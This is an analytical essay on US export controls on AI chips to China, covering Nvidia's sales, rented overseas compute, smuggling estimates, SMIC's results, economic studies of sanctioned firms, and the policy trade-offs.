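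Chinese AI depends on imported chips most for training, though the evidence is thin. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from the business intelligence company WireScreen, counts only two models trained on Chinese chips among 22 notable ones built in China. Epoch AI's earlier *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that none of the leading Chinese developers relied mainly on domestic chips, and attributed this to defects and to supply being split among many companies.

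The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a newer study of leading Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The study found numerical patterns in the weights that suggest the developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose export to China has always been banned. US officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of using them. Even if the study is right, the patterns cannot show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

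### What Nvidia could sell to China

Before the controls, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market. Each time Washington tightened the rules, the company designed a new chip that fell just within them. ChinaTalk gives these estimates of legal sales, mostly from Epoch AI's data:

| Chip | Period of legal sale | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
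| A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

The October 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links and left arithmetic speed almost unchanged. The resulting H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so the first year of controls on AI chips had little effect on Chinese buyers.

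In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its link-speed test with one based on performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Performance density is roughly a chip's processing power divided by the area of its die. The new test stopped Nvidia from selling the A800 and H800 to China, and made it harder to get round the limit on processing power by combining several small, fast dies.

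Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running trained models. Each H20 moves about 4 TB of data a second, compared with 3.2 TB for a 910C and probably half that for a 910B. The 1.5 million H20s therefore have about twice the memory bandwidth of all the 910Bs and 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count. Totals in H100-equivalents don't reflect this, so they understate how much China relied on Nvidia for running trained models.

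In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. It relented in July, but by then Beijing had begun to discourage purchases. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the following quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). It had sold almost $18 billion worth before the ban.

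### The H200s that Beijing kept out

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100. The formal rule followed in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the rule's conditions: a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's sales to American customers, and the US government collected a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the country. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

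Chinese officials had meanwhile asked those three companies how many H200s they wanted. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials were considering limiting each company's imports based on how many Chinese chips it also bought. That would let AI companies buy some of the chips they wanted without taking customers from Huawei and Cambricon.

Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026 US officials still described exports of the chip as "minimal", and TrendForce's checks with suppliers in August found shipments highly uncertain. Sales then picked up, and in the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. If they cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, like an H100, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Reuters' sources, quoted in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved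 H200 AI Chips To China*, said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, which is consistent with this estimate.

The same sources said that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. This number is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since 600,000 chips would cost at least $15 billion. Nvidia may have sold some of them in earlier quarters or not yet sold them, or the count may be too high. If the count is right, Beijing was holding back chips with about two thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

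On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's sales forecast for the current quarter, which runs to late January 2027, includes no sales of these chips to China.

Chinese designers will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Nvidia's licensed sales that year total about 100,000, Chinese chips will have 92 percent of the official market, close to TrendForce's forecast. But if smugglers also bring in about 480,000, Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, the Chinese share of all new chips in the country would be about two thirds.

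### Why Chinese customers still brought Nvidia $7.9 billion

In the quarter to 26 July 2026, when hardly any H200s were reaching China, Nvidia took in $7.9 billion from customers headquartered there, according to its filing as reported by Observer. That is nearly half of the $17.1 billion that Asianet Newsable gives for China and Hong Kong in all of 2024, though customers may not be counted the same way in both figures.

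This is because the filing sorts customers by where they are headquartered, while export rules also depend on where the chips go. A Chinese server maker that buys Nvidia chips and sells the machines in Europe counts as a Chinese customer. So does a Chinese company that buys gaming graphics cards or car chips, most of which are not subject to export controls.

Chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies may account for more of the money. Nvidia often sells through intermediaries, but Epoch AI thinks it counts the final user as the buyer when it reports how much the big American cloud companies buy. Nvidia may do the same for ByteDance or Alibaba. The total alone does not show how large each part is, but none of them requires a restricted chip to enter China.

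The $7.9 billion probably also leaves out much Chinese demand. After Washington restricted overseas rental in November, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That averages at least $11 billion a quarter. The comparison is loose because sales are growing and the new rule also affects non-Chinese customers, but it suggests that Nvidia records many of the chips Chinese companies use as sales to the foreign cloud companies that own them.

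### Chips rented abroad

The 2023 rules barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. They did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and sold a Chinese company time on them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

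Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's estimate. The estimate depends most on a cluster that Oracle and ByteDance are developing in Johor, Malaysia. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and ChinaTalk added an allowance for undiscovered arrangements. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range for American cloud companies alone, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit is all the computing power those companies have available to rent, whether or not Chinese customers use it.

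Chinese companies can probably use these overseas chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data to and from China. The chips in a training run need fast connections to one another, but the engineers can be thousands of kilometres away. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on advanced Nvidia chips abroad, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Chinese limits on sending users' data overseas are a more likely obstacle, and they would affect some models much more than others.

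The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a Chinese-owned company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure of computing power multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. A small company could run its models on that many, but Meta used about 16,000 to train Llama 3.1.

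The limit applies to linked data centres together, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting an order between several buildings. It can also apply to chips already installed, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is American and meets reporting requirements.

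The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media. That could help ByteDance a great deal, since TikTok runs on one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so in December the rule's effect on the supply of rented chips was not yet visible. The Bureau maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. Its earlier advice on cloud computing weakens that claim, and a data centre operator may well challenge it.

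### Smuggled chips

Smugglers leave no sales figures, so Epoch AI estimated their trade from two directions. The first starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains:

1. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 missing or diverted chips, equal to 282,000 H100s.
2. Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may have gone elsewhere, so Epoch AI reduces the total.
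3. It then assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of all smuggling and scales the figure up. The quarter is a guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

The first estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second is about 700,000, found by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adding an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling. Epoch AI combines the two estimates to reach 660,000.

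| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Because the three estimates are related, they confirm one another less than they seem to. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk used that figure as its starting point, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the method. Single cases can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of one indictment.

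Prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. The indictment traces $510 million worth to China, and the charges have not been tested in court. The Supermicro case and a second one, Megaspeed, make up about 90 percent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list.

Customs records provide a more independent check on estimates of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the servers may have been ordinary servers rather than AI servers, but such a large gap in trade with one country makes the lowest estimates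 of smuggling hard to believe.

Some smaller cases have ended in convictions. Savov reported in December 2025, in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*, that the owner of a Houston company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In all, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration.

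#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia found machines equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. The other 50,000, mostly Blackwells, would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, or 39 percent of the total on Epoch AI's list. There is no proof that any of them went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did. Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that Nvidia had counted every chip deployed at Megaspeed.

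The US government confirmed on 17 November 2026 that it was criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected chip export violations, but it announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department permitted its shipments to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law.

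Huang resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US agencies suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies the allegation, and investigators have not reached a conclusion. Beijing was already blocking H200s before he resigned, so his departure does not explain why so few had reached China by then. Nvidia's halt came five days after he left, but the company has not linked the two. The scandal may matter more for supply through Southeast Asia, where Nvidia and its distributors now have strong reasons to check their customers more carefully.

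### What Chinese companies buy when they can choose

Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have spoken of a shortage of advanced chips. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the November rule on rented chips "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. These statements need some caution, because a shortage is also a convenient explanation for slow progress and an argument for looser rules, but the companies' purchases support them.

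Chinese buyers pay far more than the normal price for smuggled Nvidia chips, even though Nvidia will not repair them. Epoch AI lists one deal in which about 2,000 chips sold for $103 million, compared with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million. The Financial Times found that when the H20 was banned in 2025, dealers sold at least $1 billion of restricted chips in about three months. The most popular was the B200, then one of Nvidia's best chips. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* quotes Nvidia's reply that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

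Beijing would also have little need to limit imports of the H200 if Chinese companies preferred Huawei's chips. The rise in the domestic share of new purchases, from 41 percent to perhaps 90 percent in a year, therefore partly reflects what the US and Chinese governments allow. The share would probably fall if both allowed unrestricted H200 sales to China.

Chinese engineers prefer Nvidia's chips partly out of habit and partly because they have years of code written for its CUDA software. DeepSeek, for example, went back to Nvidia chips to train R2 but expects to run V4 on Ascend. Companies like DeepSeek seem willing to run their models on Chinese chips, but they still want Nvidia's for training.

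## Whether the controls have slowed China or hastened its independence

The controls have probably both slowed China and hastened its independence. The first claim is about how good China's chips are and how many it has, while the second is about the share of those chips it makes itself. That share can rise even when the quality and number of chips barely change.

Nvidia's share of AI accelerator sales in China fell from 55 percent in 2025 to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. These figures imply total sales of about 2 million chips in six months, the same pace as in 2025. If IDC counted the same way in both periods, Chinese companies took a much larger share of a market that had not grown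 in units. The total computing power sold probably did grow, because Huawei's Ascend chips are faster than the Nvidia H20s they replaced.

### How the controls slowed Huawei and SMIC

The argument that the controls slowed China usually starts with Huawei:

1. Before the controls, Huawei could use the best chip factories in the world.
2. The controls ended that access.
3. No Chinese foundry could offer the same quality at a similar cost.
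4. Without the controls, Huawei would have kept up with its competitors.

The first two premises are well supported. According to Ahmad and Wagner, Huawei was the only customer for N7+, TSMC's first process to use EUV. In 2020, Huawei and Apple were among the first to use N5. TSMC then stopped supplying Huawei, which did not return to its own flagship phone chips until 2023, when SMIC made them on its 7 nm process.

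The third premise holds too. Even in late 2025, SMIC could at best match the density of TSMC's N6, and at higher cost, so Huawei's best phone chip was made on a less dense process than the one it had used five years earlier. The fourth premise can't be proved but is likely, since Apple moved to TSMC's 3 nm process in 2023 and Huawei had the money and the designers to follow.

This is strong evidence about Huawei but weaker evidence about Chinese manufacturing. China had no 5 nm factory to lose in 2020, and Huawei's break with TSMC gave SMIC a large and demanding customer. The lack of EUV scanners does hold SMIC back, but it is hard to say how much more advanced it would be with them, because it would still have had to learn to use them well.

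Most of this evidence also concerns measures that predate the October 2022 rules. The clearest sign that later controls slowed China is the shortage of HBM.

### How the controls helped Chinese suppliers

The opposing argument is that the controls give Chinese toolmakers customers. A new chipmaking machine has faults that its maker can find only on a working production line, and a factory that can buy the best foreign machine has no reason to put up with them. If Washington bans the foreign machine, or might ban it next year, the factory has to consider the Chinese supplier. The supplier then earns money and learns from its mistakes, partly at the state's expense.

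There is good evidence that the controls have hastened China's push for independence. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market more than tripled in the three years to 2025, and SMIC began testing a Chinese immersion scanner, a kind of machine that chipmakers had previously refused to switch on. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls limit China's access to frontier technology in the short term while "inadvertently catalyzing" a more unified and urgent push for autonomy.

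Know-how is also spreading between Chinese companies. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong's group on government orders, and would not have chosen to do so itself. Researchers at Peking University have built a prototype of the design software that LogicFolding needs, which can lay out a circuit on two dies at once. Neither the licensed processes nor the prototype can yet replace TSMC or Synopsys, but a company with access to foreign suppliers would have had less use for them.

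HBM fits this argument poorly, because CXMT has barely begun to produce it although customers are eager to buy it. Guaranteed demand helps a supplier most when its product already nearly works.

### SMIC's record quarter

Those who argue that the controls have hastened China's independence often cite SMIC's results for the third quarter of 2026. Revenue rose 33.9 percent from a year earlier to a record $3.19 billion. Net profit more than doubled to $428.4 million, and the factories ran at 97.3 percent of capacity, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Chinese customers provided 90.8 percent of revenue, up from 86.2 percent a year earlier.

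Part of that increase was SMIC's own choice. Global Times reports that demand from Chinese customers grew faster than overall demand and that SMIC reallocated capacity to serve them.

The results are weak evidence about advanced chips. Smartphones, the best-known use of SMIC's most advanced processes, provided 14.3 percent of wafer revenue, 7.2 percentage points less than a year earlier, according to 世界新聞網's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*. Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, analysed SMIC's accounts in 聯合新聞網's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元* (2026). He too found that growth came mainly from the parts that surround AI processors, and also from chips for industry and cars. The great majority of SMIC's output is still at 28 nm and above. Tung represents a government with an interest in playing down SMIC's success, but most of his figures come from the company's own reports and from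 TrendForce.

State support has been important to SMIC's profits:

| Support for SMIC | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Government grants | 2018–2025 | $2.72 billion |
| Government grants | 2025 | $473 million |
| Tax relief | 2025 | $220 million |
| Investment by minority shareholders in subsidiaries, including state funds | 2025 | $1.92 billion |

The grants over those eight years equalled 49 percent of SMIC's operating profit. Without them, SMIC would have made an operating loss in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2023. In the first nine months of 2026, the income category that includes grants was only 22 percent of operating profit, although SMIC often books much of the year's grant income in the last quarter. SMIC is closer than it was in 2023 to the self-financing growth that Chinese state media describe, but the state still pays for part of that growth.

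### What China would have built anyway

To measure the effect of the controls, we would need to compare China today with how it would have developed without them. A comparison with China in 2021 would attribute to the controls the effects of everything else that has happened since.

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the October 2022 controls. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes the national chip fund's 2024 phase as the third round of state-led investment in a decade. The first two date from 2014 and 2019. China also came to dominate solar panels and batteries without a comparable ban on foreign technology, so subsidies and a huge home market can sometimes be enough to build a dominant industry.

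The AI boom raised demand for chips everywhere, so a memory maker in any country would have had a good year. Global Times' *China’s semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026) cites an industry forecast that world chip sales will rise 90 percent in 2026, with memory accounting for much of the growth. CXMT's third-quarter revenue was about seven times that of a year earlier, which the company attributes to higher memory prices as well as higher output.

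World market share is a better test because it removes industry-wide growth. SMIC's revenue grew by almost half between 2023 and 2025, yet its share of the world foundry market was 5.3 percent in 2022, 5.7 percent in 2024 and 5.3 percent again in 2025. Tung explains that most of the market's growth was in advanced chips for AI, which SMIC can make only in small numbers. By this measure, the controls have not helped SMIC catch up, and they may even have reduced its share, since with EUV it could have competed for more of the advanced chip orders.

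In other parts of the industry, such as chipmaking tools, the timing better supports the argument that the controls hastened China's independence. China had subsidised domestic tools for years without persuading its factories to buy many of them, and the big increase in purchases came after 2022. Some of that increase would have happened anyway as the tools improved, but the threat of losing foreign suppliers gave factories their own reason to buy them.

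Without any controls, China would probably now have much more computing power, a more capable SMIC and a weaker Huawei chip business. Its AI companies would run largely on Nvidia chips, and its toolmakers would have a smaller share of their home market. These are judgements that nobody can test directly.

### What studies of companies have found

Economists have tried to build the missing comparison for individual companies. Most use difference-in-differences, which compares changes in companies affected by a control with changes in similar companies that were not affected.

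In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) studied 149 Chinese companies that the United States had put on the Entity List. Compared with similar companies, their revenue fell by 58 percent, their total assets by 36 percent and their employment by 33 percent. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent after one year to 82 percent after five. The companies' solvency, their ability to pay long-term debts, did not change significantly. Albertson and colleagues conclude that listing shrinks companies but does not, on average, drive them out of business.

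The study could use only 149 of 1,227 listed entities. It required at least three years of accounts after the listing, so companies that closed quickly would be missing. If a listed company moved its business to an unlisted sister company, the move would appear in the data as a loss. The average company in the study was also far smaller than SMIC, with revenue of about 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) before its listing. SMIC has grown a great deal since it was listed in December 2020. Small companies may suffer most because the state has less reason to rescue them.

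#### Research and patents

Studies of how export controls affect innovation have found mixed results. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) examines a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 before it took effect, which allowed the study to compare importers of the restricted goods with importers of the removed ones.

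The US export rule cut Chinese companies' access to technology and also pushed them to invent more. The affected companies' imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign sellers did not make up for the lost American goods. The companies raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Their Chinese suppliers' patents in the restricted technologies rose by 361 percent, though from a low base.

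*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found the opposite effect on patents. It matched companies on the Entity List with others that had similar patent histories. Patent applications by the listed companies fell by 9.9 percent, or 14 percent when adjusted for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors. This may explain why the 2007 rule, which restricted goods without marking companies as partners to avoid, had a different effect.

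Studies of research spending tend to find an increase. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that being placed on the Entity List raised both research spending and patent applications among companies on China's stock exchanges. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that research spending rose by 16.58 percent relative to company size or sales, partly because of government subsidies, but that innovation output hardly changed or fell. Spending is easier to measure than technical progress, and a patent does not establish that a factory can make a chip at a good yield.

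The studies agree most about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the Chinese fields that supply knowledge to the restricted ones. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, found that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and also bought more from their existing suppliers in other countries. Listed companies tend to shrink, while other Chinese companies gain customers and patents. This is roughly what we should expect if the controls both lower capability and raise the domestic share.

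None of these studies measures how the 2022 controls affected China's most advanced chips. Their samples cover many industries and mostly earlier rules.

#### The cost to American companies

Crosignani and colleagues, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also found that when the United States restricted a Chinese customer, the share prices of its American suppliers fell by about 2.5 percent more than expected. The suppliers lost $130 billion in market value in total. They also lost revenue and cut jobs, and they found no replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

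CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared research at 30 leading chip companies in the two years before and after each set of controls. Research spending rose 68 percent at the companies that the 2022 controls affected and 27 percent at the others. The controls did not cause that difference. They targeted AI chips, whose makers were already enjoying a boom. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much Nvidia would have spent with free access to China, but it does rule out a collapse in research.

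*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion of chip sales in the first year after a hypothetical complete break with China. This supports the argument that the controls hasten China's independence less than the $77 billion figure suggests, because companies in mainland China would gain only $9 billion of sales, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would gain about $62 billion between them.

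CEPA, a Washington think tank, has cited the New York study and research on dual-use controls as signs that American policy is "boomeranging". The controls have cost American suppliers money, but that is not evidence that China gained an equal amount, or that its chips are better than they would have been without the controls.

### Whether the shortage shows in AI models

Chinese AI models are worse than American ones, as expected if computing power matters and China is short of it, but the gap is much smaller than the difference in chips would suggest. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the gap on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, whereas Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's.

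Chinese companies seem to have trained most of their leading models on Nvidia hardware, so the small gap doesn't show that Chinese chips are good enough. It also doesn't show that the controls failed, because without them China might have caught up or moved ahead. The gap might also have been about the same, if talent and research methods matter more than chips.

A laboratory that follows others can also save computing power by reading about methods that worked elsewhere, which lets it skip the failed experiments, and by training its model on a stronger model's answers. These savings shrink as it catches up with the leaders. A country could therefore stay a few months behind with modest computing power but need far more to take the lead.

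A gap of a given number of months also matters more when models are improving quickly. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks about 30% to 50% as long as the leading model can.

Tests of the best models also don't measure how many users a company can serve. Serving a model to millions of people takes many more chips than training it, so a shortage may lead to high prices, slow answers or limits on use even while test scores stay close. Recent rules will also take time to show an effect. The restriction on rented chips took effect only in November 2026, so it could not have affected models released that year. A better test would track the gap over several years and record how much computing power each model used.

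### Tighter controls or more sales

People who stress the delay want to tighten the controls where China is weakest: lithography, maintenance of existing scanners, and machines for making high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese factories already have decent substitutes for many etching and deposition machines, so banning those would do less. Banning a machine gives Chinese toolmakers customers who can't buy elsewhere, but in lithography those customers may have to wait years for a good product.

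It is risky for the United States to impose controls alone. Crosignani and colleagues note that Chinese companies bought more of ASML's scanners while only the United States had restrictions, and CSIS's study of research spending recommends that new controls be multilateral. Controls on named companies may also become less effective if SMIC's processes spread to Hua Hong and others, which is a reason to prefer rules that cover the whole country.

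Others argue that the US should sell China more chips. In their view, each Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre takes a sale from Huawei and keeps programmers working in CUDA. American companies would also keep the revenue, and Washington could threaten to cut off supplies in a crisis. Chinese companies' strong preference for Nvidia supports the argument about Huawei and CUDA.

Beijing can block the plan, however, as it largely did with the H200. Chinese officials have learned from past controls that American supply can stop at any time, so they are unlikely to let the country become dependent again. Sales also add to China's computing power at once, while any damage to Huawei would take years. Washington can't take back chips once they are sold. Renting China access to chips located abroad would preserve more leverage, because the owner can switch off access, but the November rule restricts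 such rentals as well.

From December 2025 the Trump administration combined the two policies, allowing sales of the H200 while keeping the rules on chipmaking machines. In principle this reduces demand for Huawei's chips and limits SMIC's ability to make them, but it gives Chinese AI companies more computing power now. American politics has since moved towards restriction. After Jensen Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China.

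Much of the remaining disagreement is about which time period matters most, so Feith and Huang could accept every figure in this debate and still recommend opposite policies. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI development will be decisive should value a delay highly, even if China ends up with a complete supply chain in the late 2030s, while someone who expects a rivalry lasting decades should worry more about losing the Chinese market and the leverage that comes with it.
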